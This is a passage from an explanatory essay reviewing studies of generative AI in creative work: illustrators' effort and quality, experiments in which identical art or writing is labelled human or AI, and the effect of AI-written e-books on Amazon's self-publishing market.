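Without AI, every half-hour adds at least six points, so she works the full 150 minutes and finishes with 66. With AI, the second half-hour adds six points but the third would add only three, less than the five points a half-hour is worth to her, so she stops after an hour with 61. The AI-aided picture is better after any given amount of time, but the one she hands in is five points worse. By her own standard she has done well, because she gave up five points to save three half-hours. A client who pays a fixed fee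 gets the weaker picture. If she spends the saved time on another picture, the result is more work of slightly lower quality, which is roughly what critics of the tools predict.

The real illustrators seem to have reasoned in a similar way. They were more likely to stop when the previous 15 minutes had brought little improvement, and this tendency was about equally strong with and without AI. The "worse motivation" in the paper's title is therefore a little misleading. The illustrators were as willing as before to spend time improving their work, but each extra hour improved it less with AI. Some of the 36 percent would also have done worse on a second picture without AI, so the tool did not cause all of those lower scores.

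Unlike the researchers who studied writing, Chen, Gong and colleagues found no loss of variety. But they compared one-sentence descriptions of the pictures, which can show whether two illustrators chose the same scene, and not whether they shared a style. Zhou and Lee found that convergence was most consistent in style.

### Learning a craft or going round it

An illustrator who stops after an hour also gets less practice. Whether that matters depends on what a novice wants. For *Exploring Opportunities to Support Novice Visual Artists' Inspiration and Ideation* (2025), Peng, Qian and colleagues interviewed 13 novice artists about how they find ideas, then built six prototype AI tools and discussed them with novices in workshops. Few interviewees wanted software to finish a picture for them. They wanted help finding reference images and seeing how several would look together, and they wanted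 someone to teach them techniques and point out mistakes early. One had coloured and shaded a whole figure before noticing that an arm was in the wrong perspective.

Some of them worried that looking to AI for ideas would displace their own. One had imagined a character with a round face, but the generated image showed a different one. The artist said, "I'm sad that I didn't articulate that myself first". Others said that generated pictures contained anatomical errors that could mislead a learner.

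Only three of the 13 interviewees named an AI tool they had used, so the interviews mostly record hopes and fears. They all already drew, often to relax or to keep a journal, so skipping the drawing would take away what they enjoyed. The study would not have included the security guard who couldn't draw a stick figure. He may not want to learn to draw, and he loses little by skipping it.

A tool can also leave the drawing to the artist. In *Artly*, Rajabli, Wiethoff and Zhang (2026) built a program that comments on an artist's unfinished picture, suggests improvements and links to tutorials made by a human teacher. Thirty-eight digital artists, mostly young but experienced, tried it on their own work. Most found it helpful for learning, except the most skilled, who thought the comments lacked depth. Participants whose version could also generate variations of their picture used the feedback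 slightly less. They reported feeling more creative, but gave slightly lower scores when asked about new ideas for their work.

This evidence is encouraging but weak. Rajabli, who teaches digital art online, recruited the participants through his own network, and the study recorded their opinions of the tool but did not test whether they drew better afterwards. Jo and Raghavan's review of earlier experiments is discouraging about tools that do the creative work. Some of those experiments found that people did better with AI but that their unaided creative work could suffer once they no longer had it. These studies suggest that novices learn little from asking for a finished picture and may learn something from asking for criticism, but none of them measured how much.

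### Whether the gap narrows

The illustrators' experiment is the best test of skill, because judges first scored a picture each person had made without AI. In the group that never used AI, people who did well on the first picture tended to do well on the second, with a correlation of 0.43 (1 would mean that the first score predicted the second perfectly). Among those who used AI, drawing skill counted for much less, and the correlation was 0.13, which is hard to tell from zero.

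Chen, Gong and colleagues interpret this as a levelling of technical skill. That is plausible, but the correlation would also fall if the generator made results depend more on luck, or if it rewarded a different skill, such as writing prompts or spotting a promising image. The weakest quarter of illustrators improved most, but the differences between the quarters were too small to rule out chance. The comparison group of 51 is also small.

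None of the three studies compared complete beginners with established professionals. Doshi and Hauser recruited members of the public, Zhou and Lee studied a site used mostly by hobbyists, and the illustrators were mainly trained people early in their careers. *A Systematic Review of User Attitudes Toward GenAI* (2025) describes a more direct comparison, in which people rated AI-generated pictures prompted by professional artists, by novices and by AI. They rated the professionals' pictures the most creative and the novices' the least. Writing a prompt takes no skill with a brush, so the professionals' advantage must come from knowing what to ask for. The novices' ranking below the AI also counts against the view that most people lack only the means to carry out their ideas.

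The tools therefore narrow the gap most clearly in how quickly people can produce competent work and in how strangers rate short pieces. They have also spread new subjects among more artists, mainly by increasing the number of attempts. They have done much less for the best work. The most inventive writers gained nothing from AI ideas, and illustrators who worked to the time limit finished at about the same level with or without the generator. Beginners, like everyone else, can now reach a passable standard in minutes, but work that stands out still depends on judgement and on effort that the tools make less rewarding.

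## Experiments in which the same work is labelled human or AI

The people who judged the stories and illustrations in those experiments didn't know which ones AI had helped to make. Real readers and buyers often know or suspect, and that could undo what a beginner gains from the tool. Psychologists test this with label experiments, in which only the stated origin of a work changes.

### One experiment, step by step

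Bellaiche, Shahi and colleagues (2023), in *Humans versus AI*, used only AI paintings, so that no real difference between human and AI pictures could affect the ratings. They took thirty from the image-making website Artbreeder, half abstract and half showing recognisable things. Each of 149 people recruited online saw all thirty, with each painting randomly captioned "human-created" or "AI-created" for each person.

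The same painting was therefore captioned as human-made for some people and AI-made for others. Good paintings were as likely as bad ones to get either caption, so over thousands of ratings the two groups of paintings were about equally good.

People scored each painting from 1 to 5 on how much they liked it, how beautiful and how profound it was, and how much money it was worth. They also had to say who had made it according to the caption, and the researchers dropped the 113 of 4,470 sets of ratings where the answer was wrong. This shows that people read the captions, but they may not have believed them. Anyone who didn't believe them would probably have scored both groups alike, so the effect of believing the caption may be somewhat larger than the measured one.

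The human caption raised all four scores. Bellaiche and colleagues reported the gaps as Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is moderate. A second experiment, in which 148 new people rated the same paintings on the five-point scale, gave similar results.

| Rating | Cohen's d (first experiment) | How often a "human" score beats an "AI" score | Gap in points out of 5 (second experiment) |
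|---|---|---|---|
| Liking | 0.17 | 55% | 0.24 |
| Beauty | 0.22 | 56% | 0.23 |
| Profundity | 0.47 | 63% | 0.37 |
| Worth | 0.61 | 67% | 0.52 |

The third column converts d into the chance that one person's average score for the "human" paintings is higher than another person's average for the "AI" ones, assuming that scores follow a bell curve. If captions made no difference, that chance would be 50 percent. It is 55 percent for liking, a difference hardly anyone would notice, and two in three for worth.

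People enjoyed paintings labelled as AI-made nearly as much as those labelled as human-made, but thought them shallower and much less valuable. Saying that AI made a picture therefore makes little difference to someone who wants it for the living room, but it could lower the price a seller gets if people pay what they say a picture is worth.

Other labels also affect how people judge identical things. Bellaiche and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people preferred artworks described as originals to identical works described as forgeries, and another in which people enjoyed wine more when they thought it was expensive. People probably value art labelled as AI less partly because they ordinarily take a work's history into account.

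### How large the effect is across many experiments

A single experiment with thirty pictures from one website could be a fluke. De Rooij (2025), in *Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art*, pooled the results of many, a method called meta-analysis. He sorted the measurements by the part of the experience they concerned:

- **Sensory judgements**, such as how colourful or vivid a picture looks, showed a small negative effect of the AI label (6 studies).
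- **Emotion and valuation**, which includes liking, beauty and awe, also showed a small negative effect (27 studies).
- **Meaning**, which includes profundity, creativity and the skill people see in the work, showed a moderate negative effect (26 studies).

This is close to what Bellaiche and colleagues found. Telling people that AI made a picture slightly reduces their pleasure in it and more clearly reduces how much meaning they see in it. The sensory result, that people report seeing duller colours in an identical image, is the oddest and rests on the fewest studies.

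The size of the effect varied a great deal. Older participants were more biased than younger ones, and online experiments found more bias than those in laboratories or galleries. Art with recognisable subjects showed a smaller loss of meaning than abstract art, but a larger loss of emotional connection. De Rooij doubts that the bias is a fixed feature of how people look at art. Interviewed for Dolan (2026), *Bias against AI art is so deep it changes how viewers perceive*, he compared it to early resistance to photography and suggested that it may pass.

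The age difference is weaker evidence of a generational change than it looks. A meta-analysis compares studies that differ in many ways besides participants' age, and Bellaiche and colleagues found no link between age and bias in their first experiment. Young people can also be strongly biased. In *Will people embrace AI art?*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested Chinese students with an average age of about 21 in a laboratory, where de Rooij's results would predict a weak effect. The students rated paintings labelled as human work higher for creativity, beauty, delicacy and liking.

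The best evidence for fiction and poetry comes from *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, in which Raj, Berg and Seamans report sixteen experiments with more than 27,000 people, run between March 2023 and June 2024. Most used pieces written by ChatGPT, which some readers thought a person had written. Readers who knew about the AI gave ratings 6.2 percent lower on average, according to the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware*. That is about a third of a point on a piece that would otherwise get five out of seven. The effect was negative and statistically significant in 14 of the 16 experiments, with an effect size (d) of 0.24, according to the magazine summary *The authenticity penalty*.

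That loss is small, but it is nearly as large as the gain that Doshi and Hauser's writers got from GPT-4's ideas when readers didn't know about the help. The scales and tasks differ, so one figure can't simply be subtracted from the other. Still, the comparison suggests that a writer who discloses that she used AI could lose most of that gain.

Dolan (2026), in *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*, lists the ways Raj and colleagues tried to remove the effect. They switched between poetry and prose and between human and alien characters. They asked some readers to judge coherence instead of artistry, had others first read about how capable AI is, and gave the software a name and a gender. None of these changes reliably reduced the effect.

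### Why the label lowers ratings

People tend to value things more when they think somebody worked hard on them, and a picture that software produces in seconds seems to take little effort. In the second experiment by Bellaiche and colleagues, people also rated how much effort each painting had taken. Each extra point of effort was associated with 0.23 more points of liking for paintings labelled human, but only 0.11 for those labelled AI. Viewers seem to give people more credit for effort than they give machines. But the same people gave both ratings within moments of each other, and someone who already likes a painting may assume that it took effort.

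Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of perceived effort more directly by inventing a program. They told 60 students that a company had spent four years and 500 million yuan on "SuperPainter", which took 30 to 40 minutes over each picture. The students then rated paintings labelled as the work of human artists, SuperPainter or ordinary AI. They thought SuperPainter had put in more effort than ordinary AI and rated its paintings as more creative, beautiful and delicate, though they liked them no better. Paintings labelled as human work still got the highest ratings. Perceived effort therefore probably explains part of the gap between the human and AI labels. The experiment can't show how much, because a program that costs 500 million yuan also sounds like a better program.

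A second possible cause is that an AI picture has no story behind it, since it doesn't come from anyone's experience. Bellaiche and colleagues asked people how far they could imagine a story in each painting, and the ratings were lower on average for paintings labelled "AI". But each extra point on this scale added 0.23 points of liking for "AI" paintings, compared with 0.14 for "human" ones, so imagining a story may make up for the lack of one behind the picture. In fiction, Raj and colleagues found that the best explanation for the lower ratings was that readers thought AI writing less authentic.

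Zhang and colleagues tried to change how much attention people paid to emotion by telling one group to think about the feelings and story in each painting and another to study technique. The instructions made no difference to how much attention the groups reported paying to emotion. Both groups paid more attention to it when the caption named a human, which partly accounted for those paintings' higher ratings. The researchers hadn't planned that analysis, so the finding is tentative.

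People who believe creativity is uniquely human may rate AI art lower to defend that belief. *Defending humankind* reports four experiments with 1,708 people, who found the same work less creative and less awe-inspiring when it was labelled as AI-made. The effect was stronger among people who believed more firmly that creativity is uniquely human, according to PsyPost's *Artworks are perceived as less creative and aesthetically valuable*. Because participants already held this belief, something else about them could explain the stronger effect.

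Zhang and colleagues came closer to a causal test by varying how threatening AI seemed. They asked 120 students to choose one painting from each of 40 pairs, in which one was labelled as the work of a company's artists and the other as AI work. Half the students read that the company wanted the software to help its artists, and half read that it wanted the software to replace them. Both groups chose the human label more often, and the second group did so by a wider margin. The threat may have increased their bias, but there is a simpler explanation: some students in the second group may have chosen the human label to help the artists keep their jobs, whatever they thought of the paintings.

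Many people object to AI art on moral grounds, mainly because companies train the software on artists' work without consent. Ionela Bara, who studies the psychology of art at ETH Zurich, describes an experiment on these moral views in Scientific American's *People who know more about AI art find it less ethical*. She and her colleagues showed 100 people AI pictures in the style of the Spanish painter Joaquín Sorolla. Half of the participants first read a short explanation of how the software learns from a large collection of art and its descriptions. They found making such pictures less acceptable than the other half did, especially for money or acclaim, but found the pictures just as attractive. Hearing that some of the works had been sold or praised didn't change their moral view.

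So a person can like an AI picture and still disapprove of it. Moral objection is therefore a poor explanation for lower beauty ratings, but a plausible one for refusing to buy. Bara also tested whether people automatically link AI art with "bad" when they have to respond very quickly, and found no strong tendency to. She concludes that people learn their moral resistance over time. The test is evidence against an instinctive dislike, but it can't show that the resistance is learned.

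The bias may also be particular to art, as people apparently care less about where a practical idea came from. When Zhang and colleagues had 102 students rate suggested uses for new materials, such as preserving flowers in resin, an AI label made no significant difference to how novel or useful the students found the ideas.

### A penalty for AI or a premium for people

If people rate the same work lower when it is labelled "AI" than when it is labelled "human", the "AI" label may be lowering ratings or the "human" label may be raising them. Researchers need a third group that sees no label to tell which, and Bellaiche and colleagues didn't include one.

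*Perception of AI-Generated Music* (Stammer, Strauss and Knees, 2025) reports a similar experiment. The researchers made 76 instrumental pieces with the AI music generators Suno and Stable Audio and had 178 people rate 18 each. They told one group that AI had composed the music and another that it came from film soundtracks. The pieces labelled as soundtracks scored 3.18 out of 5 for liking, and those labelled as AI scored 2.88. A third group, which the researchers call unlabelled, gave 2.87.

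This may not be a premium for human work, even though ratings were no lower with the AI label than with no label. The researchers had told the unlabelled group that some pieces were by people and some by AI, and asked them to guess which was which. Suspecting AI seems to have lowered their ratings as much as being told a piece was by AI. The "soundtrack" label also suggests more than human authorship, including a professional composer, a producer who chose the piece and a film to imagine while listening, any of which could raise the score.

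The size of the effect is uncertain too. When Stammer and colleagues used a stricter analysis that allowed for differences between listeners, the soundtrack advantage shrank to about 0.2 points and was no longer statistically significant. They conclude that general attitudes to AI explain most of the difference. But attitudes predicted how much people liked the music in all three groups, including the one that thought it was hearing soundtracks, so they can't easily explain a gap between groups formed at random. The label probably matters a little, but the experiment was too small to be sure. The program that made the music mattered more, with Suno's pieces scoring about 0.6 points higher than Stable Audio's.

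In one exercise in Horton, White and Iyengar's *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity* (2023), people valued pictures labelled as AI-made 62 percent lower than pictures labelled as human-made. According to Columbia Business School, the human label raised a work's value when it appeared beside AI-labelled work, but not when it appeared beside other human art.

This helps to interpret the fiction experiments, where each reader saw a single labelled piece, with nothing to compare it to. If a human label adds nothing by itself, the lower ratings were mostly a penalty for AI. When people see the two kinds of work side by side, the one labelled human also gains from its label. This is an inference across different media, but it fits both sets of results.

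Whether buyers believe a person made a picture affects who gains from cheap AI pictures. Horton advises artists at fairs to remind buyers that much of what is for sale online comes from software, because the contrast makes their own work look better. An established painter can draw this contrast easily because people can see her paint, but a beginner who draws her own pictures and sells them online has a harder time proving that she made them. If the music experiment is a guide, she may lose something as soon as buyers start to wonder whether she used AI.

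### When nobody says who made it

Without labels, people often like AI work at least as much as human work. In *Human perception of art in the age of artificial intelligence*, van Hees, Grootswagers and colleagues (2025) showed people pairs of pictures, one by a human and one by AI, and found that they tended to prefer the AI one. In an earlier version of the paper, van Hees and colleagues (2023) compared these choices with those of a second group, who had to spot the AI picture. The AI pictures that people liked more also tended to be easier to spot, with a correlation of 0.42. This counts against the idea that AI art succeeds only when it passes for human. Something in the pictures seems both to please people and to reveal that AI made them.

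In a pretest, Horton and colleagues found that participants generally couldn't tell human from AI pictures, even when they were confident that they could. *Eyes can tell* reports the same difficulty, and found that people preferred the paintings they assumed were human. Stammer and colleagues found a similar pattern in music, where the pieces that sounded most human were also the best liked, although AI had made all of them. As in other tests without labels, people may have assumed the works were human because they liked them.

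The most demanding blind test so far compared passages of prose. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked writers with a Master of Fine Arts (MFA), the highest degree in creative writing in the United States, to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of famous authors such as Han Kang and Margaret Atwood. They gave the same instructions to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced. Then 28 readers with MFA training and 516 college-educated members of the public compared unlabelled pairs of human and AI passages, choosing which was closer to the author's style and which was better written.

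The researchers then repeated the comparison for 30 authors, using versions of ChatGPT that they had fine-tuned (trained further) on a single author's complete works. The table gives the share of choices that went to the AI passage and the odds ratios, where 1 means readers chose the two passages equally often.

| Readers | Question | AI with instructions only | AI fine-tuned on the author |
|---|---|---|---|
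| MFA-trained | Closer to the author's style | 0.16 (about 29%) | 8.16 (74%) |
| MFA-trained | Better written | 0.13 (about 27%) | 1.87 (58%) |
| General public | Closer to the author's style | 1.06 (about 51%) | 16.65 (80%) |
| General public | Better written | 1.82 (about 57%) | 5.42 (70%) |

The left-hand column shows roughly what someone without writing skills gets by typing a request. Trained writers rejected this prose about seven times in ten, while the general public slightly preferred it to the work of trained writers. This seems to be partly because trained readers recognise and dislike the habits of AI prose, such as its clichés. An automatic detector flagged 97 percent of the ordinary AI passages but only 3 percent of the fine-tuned ones, and after fine-tuning the trained writers preferred the AI passages too.

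The general readers hardly agreed about which passage was better, scoring around 0.1 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Their preference for AI is an average over very mixed tastes, so many readers preferred the human passages. The human writers were also imitating someone else, which may not bring out their best work, and a 450-word passage can't show whether a reader would keep reading a novel.

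Even so, this is strong evidence that a general audience will accept AI prose if nobody tells them what it is. It also partly supports the democratisation claim, because fine-tuning and generating text cost a median of $81 per author, which many amateurs could afford. But the prose improved because the model was trained on an author's complete books, so an amateur who uses this method to write in Atwood's voice also competes with her. Chakrabarty and colleagues present their result as evidence for the courts on whether such training harms the market for the original books.

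### From ratings to real audiences

Nearly all of this evidence consists of ratings. People give up nothing to rate a work, and Abel and Johnson found that ratings may not match what people will give up for a story. Raj and colleagues similarly found that the AI label made no detectable difference when readers could give up a ten-cent bonus to read another piece. The 62 percent discount that Horton and colleagues reported is based on what people said a picture was worth, and buyers might behave differently.

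A few buyers don't mind that art is made by AI. In early 2025 Christie's sold a collection of openly AI-made art for more than $700,000, above its estimates, while more than 6,000 artists protested. A few months earlier, a portrait of Alan Turing by the robot Ai-Da had sold for $1.08 million. Collectors who spend this much may be paying for novelty or historical significance, which a beginner's picture doesn't offer.

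Like Abel and Johnson's experiment, these studies miss people who avoid AI work altogether. Many participants came from paid survey websites and saw single pictures or short texts, with no named artist and no earlier work to compare. De Rooij found more bias in online studies, which suggests that the effect could be weaker in a gallery, and he has funding to test this.

One of the few tests with a live audience found a similar effect. For *What's Behind the Magic?*, Bruen and Jeon (2025) staged a dance performance in which projected petals, waves and stars moved with the dancer. In one version, AI supplied the images and helped to decide how they moved. Spectators who learned this only after filling in the questionnaire rated the visuals' artistic merit higher than those told beforehand. Only 21 people saw the AI version, split between two performances, and the researchers compared answers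 to 29 questions, so some differences could be due to chance.

The largest gap in this research is work that people make with AI's help. De Rooij points out that many experiments describe AI as an artist working alone, which is not how artists use it and may provoke a stronger reaction. The few tests of joint work have produced conflicting results. Horton and colleagues found that people valued pictures labelled as joint work less than those labelled human but more than those labelled AI. Raj and colleagues found that readers judged a story just as harshly when a person had used AI as a tool as when AI had written it alone.

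Fame doesn't seem to protect an artist either. In an experiment described in FIU News' *Artists and writers are often hesitant to disclose they've collaborated with AI*, people who believed that the film composer Hans Zimmer had used AI thought less of him, though they assumed he had relied on it less than another composer would have. An unknown musician can't count on that assumption, and has a reason not to disclose using AI.

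## Self-published e-books on Amazon

Unlike most participants in the label experiments, customers of Amazon's e-book store spend their own money and time, usually without knowing whether AI wrote what they are reading. Anyone can list a book there through Kindle Direct Publishing, Amazon's self-publishing service, at almost no cost and without an editor's approval. Amazon sells more than two-thirds of the world's e-books, so its store is a good place to look for the newcomers generative AI is supposed to have let in and to see how many found readers.

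### Why cheaper production might help readers

Publishers can't tell in advance which books will sell. Only about one new film in ten succeeds commercially, and the figures for books and music are similar. In *Quality Predictability and the Welfare Benefits from New Products*, Aguiar and Waldfogel (2018) worked out what this unpredictability means when releasing a new work becomes cheaper.

Publishers have to guess which works will sell, so some of those they turn down would have been hits, and releasing more works turns up more hits. If publishers could predict sales perfectly, they would already have released every book that would earn back its costs, and lower costs would add only books that sell worse than any already released. Aguiar and Waldfogel tested this on recorded music, where the number of new releases tripled between 2000 and 2008. They measured the benefit to listeners as consumer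 surplus, the value buyers get beyond what they pay. With a realistic amount of guesswork, the extra songs added nearly 20 times as much surplus as they would have if record companies had perfect foresight.

The best economic argument for the democratisation claim is that the unknown writer whom publishers rejected may be the one readers want. However, digital recording and distribution made music cheaper to release without changing how well people sang, while generative AI also changes the work and may draw in people whose books are worse on average. In that case, readers gain only if the number of books rises enough to make up for the lower average.

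The best new books can become more appealing even as the average falls. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 1,000 new books come out each month and their appeal to readers follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Then AI arrives, the number rises to 5,000 and the average falls to −0.5, while the standard deviation stays the same. The 100th-best book used to mark the top 10 percent, 1.28 above the average. It now marks the top 2 percent, 2.05 above the new average, so its appeal has risen from 1.28 to 1.55.

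| Book | 1,000 books, average 0 | 5,000 books, average −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Very best | 3.09 | 3.04 |
| 10th best | 2.33 | 2.38 |
| 100th best | 1.28 | 1.55 |
| Middle of the list | 0 | −0.5 |

A reader who reads a hundred good books is better off, although the average book is worse. A reader who only wants the biggest hit is slightly worse off. Someone who picks at random loses the most, because the chance of picking a book below the old average rises from 50 to 69 percent. Cheaper production therefore helps readers only if reviews, rankings and recommendations lead them to the better books.

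The best book gets worse in this example only because all 5,000 books are new draws from a weaker pool. If the original thousand authors kept writing the same books and other people added 4,000 more, the book at each rank would be at least as good as before. The top books would get worse only if good writers gave up, or used AI and wrote worse books. The effect on the best books therefore depends largely on what established authors did after the tools arrived.

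### Three times as many books

Waldfogel has since studied this trade-off in books. *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2026) follows the roughly ten million English-language e-books that came out on Amazon between 2020 and 2025. Earlier versions were titled *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*. The new title is more accurate, because the paper measures how many people use a book.

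Amazon doesn't publish sales, so Reimers and Waldfogel counted the customer ratings for each book in a random sample of 331,360. Newer books have had less time to be rated, so the economists estimated how many ratings each book would have six years after release. Ratings are a reasonable stand-in for sales. When Reimers and Waldfogel compared them with sales estimates for older e-books, the correlation reached about 0.6 around seven months after publication.

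New releases held steady at about 100,000 a month until mid-2022 and passed 300,000 a month in late 2025. Between the busiest month of 2022 and the busiest month of 2025, releases of travel books grew ninefold, self-help fivefold and romance threefold, while literature and fiction grew by only about a third. Much of the increase therefore consists of guidebooks and advice, which few people would call art. The growth in romance is more relevant to the claim that AI democratises art.

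Reimers and Waldfogel ran 1,000-word previews of 48,193 of the books through Pangram's AI-text detector. It flagged almost none of the books released before 2023, about 30 percent of those released in 2023, 45 percent in 2024 and more than 60 percent at the peak in 2025. They also calculated what the AI share would be if AI accounted for all the growth in releases since 2022, and got nearly the same figures. This is good evidence that AI caused most of the increase.

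*Creative Markets are being Swamped* (McLennan, 2026) reports that Bowker, which issues standard book numbers (ISBNs) in the United States, counted more than 3.5 million self-published titles with an ISBN in 2025, up 38.7 percent from the year before. Bowker's spokesman gave a different explanation for this rise, crediting companies that now sell writers every service a publisher provides. Both explanations could be right, since many Kindle books have no ISBN and the two counts cover different books.

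Most of the AI books found few readers. In the sample that Reimers and Waldfogel checked for AI, books with AI text had an average of 5.9 ratings, compared with 81.9 for the others. Part of the gap is because AI books are newer and cluster in certain subjects. After adjusting for both, AI books were still predicted to have 61 percent fewer ratings. Customers also rated them slightly lower, at 4.22 stars out of 5 compared with 4.46.

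Much as in the invented example, the average new book across the whole market drew fewer readers than before, but more books found a modest readership. The 200 most-used books in each subject and month did no better in the subjects that grew fastest, but books further down the ranking did. According to estimates in the January 2026 version, the 100th-ranked book of the month in its subject typically sells about 690 copies in five years, and the 1,000th about 57. So far AI has mostly added books at that lower level, where sales can give a hobbyist a real audience but are too few to live on.

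### What the extra books are worth to readers

Reimers and Waldfogel have sharply reduced their estimate of the benefit to readers. In January 2026 they calculated that AI could eventually raise consumer surplus by a quarter to a half. They compared the books of 2020 to 2022 with a pool two or three times as large, made up of randomly drawn copies of books from 2023 to 2025, which also multiplied the successful books that people had written without AI. In May, the NBER summary *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026) put the gain at roughly 5 percent for the actual increase in books and 10 percent if output stayed at triple its old level.

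In their May version, Reimers and Waldfogel used a more direct method, comparing everything on sale with what would be left without the AI books. The AI books added 0.4 percent to surplus in 2023, 3.3 percent in 2024 and 7.2 percent in 2025. In the latest revision, they say that surplus rose "only modestly". The January figure supports Sam Altman's promise of better entertainment for everyone, but the later ones support a much smaller claim.

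Even the 7.2 percent depends on an assumption about what people would have read instead. On the May figures, the AI books of 2025 attracted about 13 percent as much reading as that year's other books. Surplus would rise by about 13 percent if everyone who read an AI book would otherwise have read nothing, and not at all if every AI book replaced another that the reader would have liked as much. Reimers and Waldfogel chose a point between these extremes, using an estimate from their earlier research on book reviews. Other plausible choices give increases of 3.2 to 9.8 percent. Altman and his critics also disagree about what people would otherwise have read, and no one has yet measured this for AI books.

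The calculation also leaves out the time readers spend searching, and it counts even a one-star rating as use. Conversable Economist's *How Is AI Affecting the Quantity and Quality of New Books* (2026) describes the gain as real but modest, provided that people can easily ignore the weak books. Its writer, an economist who reads a lot of mysteries, many of them middling, thinks some could have done with help from AI. McLennan doubts that people can easily ignore weak work, arguing that the volume makes it nearly impossible for artists to be found and that the effort of sorting through it eventually puts people off reading and listening.

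### Who writes the AI books

New authors use AI far more than established ones. Reimers and Waldfogel collected every e-book released since 2008 in eight narrow subjects, such as romantasy (romance set in fantasy worlds) and women sleuths, and checked books by a sample of authors for AI-generated text. They found it in more than 40 percent of releases by authors whose first book came out after 2022, compared with about 10 percent of releases by authors who were already publishing before then. Established authors whose earlier books had sold poorly were more likely to use AI than successful ones.

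These differences between authors explain most of the gap in readership. In 2023, AI books in this group received on average 89 percent fewer ratings than other books. When Reimers and Waldfogel compared books by the same author, the gap was 35 percent. So weaker writers chose AI more often, but the same writer also drew fewer readers when using it. In experiments, by contrast, AI ideas helped the least inventive people write better very short stories. Like the illustrators who stopped early, writers may spend less time on each book because AI produces a passable draft so quickly.

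The gap narrowed each year up to 2025. Writers who had published several AI books did no better with the next one, so Reimers and Waldfogel attribute the narrowing to better software rather than practice. Models have improved a good deal since then, so these results may already understate what a beginner can produce.

Established authors' output in the eight subjects began to rise in 2024, and Reimers and Waldfogel add in the latest revision of their paper that the number of books these authors write without AI has stayed stable. In the market for stock images, by contrast, other researchers found that AI pictures displaced human ones. Because established authors are still writing, the logic of the invented example implies that readers of the best books have probably lost nothing so far.

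Authors are almost evenly split over using AI. BookBub, a book promotion service, surveyed 1,229 authors in April 2025, most of them self-published. Forty-five percent used AI to help with their work, 48 percent neither used it nor planned to, and the rest were undecided. More than three-quarters of those who didn't use it called it unethical. In a separate survey that November, 61 percent of writers and 42 percent of fiction authors said they used AI tools.

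These shares are much higher than the 10 percent of incumbents' books in which the detector found AI text. The most likely reason is that many authors who report using AI in surveys do so for research, outlines or advertising copy and write the prose themselves. Some may also edit AI text until a detector misses it. Opponents of the tools are better organised. Colleen Hoover, Dennis Lehane and other novelists signed an open letter asking publishers to promise never to release books "created by machines", and by April 2026 it had 448 signatures.

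### What AI novels sell

Ratings and short previews give only a rough picture of a novel's success. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses better data on a narrower market, a random sample of 14,419 genre novels released between January 2023 and March 2026. Nearly all were self-published. More than half were romances, and the rest were fantasy, crime, science fiction and general fiction. The researchers got daily Amazon sales up to the end of June 2026 from one of the five largest publishers. They also obtained the full text of every book and ran it through Pangram's detector chapter by chapter. None of the books had a disclosure about whether it contained AI text.

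Books with more than 25 percent AI text, which Chakrabarty and colleagues call substantial, made up 20 percent of titles and 12.1 percent of sales from advance orders and the first 90 days after release. They also reported results for other cut-offs, so this group can be split in two.

| Share of text detected as AI | Share of titles | Share of sales | Sales per title (average book = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
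| None | 62.9% | 71.7% | 1.14 |
| Up to 25% | 17.1% | 16.2% | 0.95 |
| 25% to 50% | 5.0% | 4.2% | 0.84 |
| More than 50% | 15.0% | 7.9% | 0.53 |

Novels with more AI-written text sold fewer copies. A book with a little AI text sold nearly as many copies as the average, but one that was mostly AI sold about half as many. Most of the people Altman calls "idea guys" would be in that bottom row. The table can't show that the AI text caused the difference, because less successful authors rely on AI more, but it suggests that being able to write still helps sell books.

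Chakrabarty and colleagues' figure of 20 percent is far below the share of AI books that Reimers and Waldfogel found, mainly because Chakrabarty and colleagues left out titles that had sold almost no copies. Their sample also excludes guidebooks and self-help, where AI text is most common.

Novels with substantial AI text had almost no sales in early 2023 and about 20 percent of the sample's sales by the second quarter of 2026. Chakrabarty and colleagues also ranked the sampled books in each genre and found that, near the end of the period, 31 percent of the books entering the top 25 had substantial AI text. These shares cover only novels released since January 2023. Readers also buy older books and traditionally published ones, so AI's share of all fiction sales is smaller.

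### Whether they dilute the market

Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that AI books have diluted the market by increasing the number of books faster than demand, so that the average book earns less. In their sample, the number of books that sold at least one copy in a quarter grew 19-fold between the first quarter of 2023 and the first quarter of 2026. Quarterly revenue grew only about ninefold, so revenue per selling book fell by roughly half.

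Those growth figures are much weaker evidence than they look, because the sample starts with only the books released in the first quarter of 2023 and adds new ones every quarter. Suppose authors release 100 books every quarter, and each book sells ten copies in its first quarter and one copy in every quarter after that. In the first quarter, 100 books sell 1,000 copies. In the thirteenth, the first quarter of 2026, 1,300 books sell 2,200 copies. The number of books has grown 13-fold while sales have only slightly more than doubled, so sales per book have dropped from 10 to 1.7, even though nobody in this example used AI and the market didn't change.

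Chakrabarty and colleagues address this by also comparing what books released in 2023 and 2025 earned from advance orders and their first 90 days on sale. Revenue per selling book fell in six of eight genres, and in seven of eight among books with no AI text. The second result is their most important, because it shows that the average didn't fall only because weak AI books joined the list.

AI may not be the reason books without AI text earned less. Launch revenue rose in 2024, including for these books, before falling in 2025. A steady flood of AI books doesn't easily explain a rise followed by a fall, so something else probably affected sales as well. The average for books without AI text would also have fallen if successful authors had started using AI and left that group. That seems unlikely, though, because Reimers and Waldfogel found that successful authors are the least likely to use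 AI.

The best evidence that AI caused the fall in launch revenue for books without AI text comes from fantasy, supernatural and horror fiction, the genre group that AI reached latest and least. It was the only one of eight groups where this revenue rose, by 35 percent. The dilution explanation predicts such a rise, but this is a single group, and fantasy may have been in fashion.

Chakrabarty and colleagues also found that books without AI text held about 88 percent of top-25 places where AI books were rarest and 63 percent where they were most common. But the number of places is fixed, so if AI books make up more of what is on sale, they will take more of the places even if other books sell as many copies as before.

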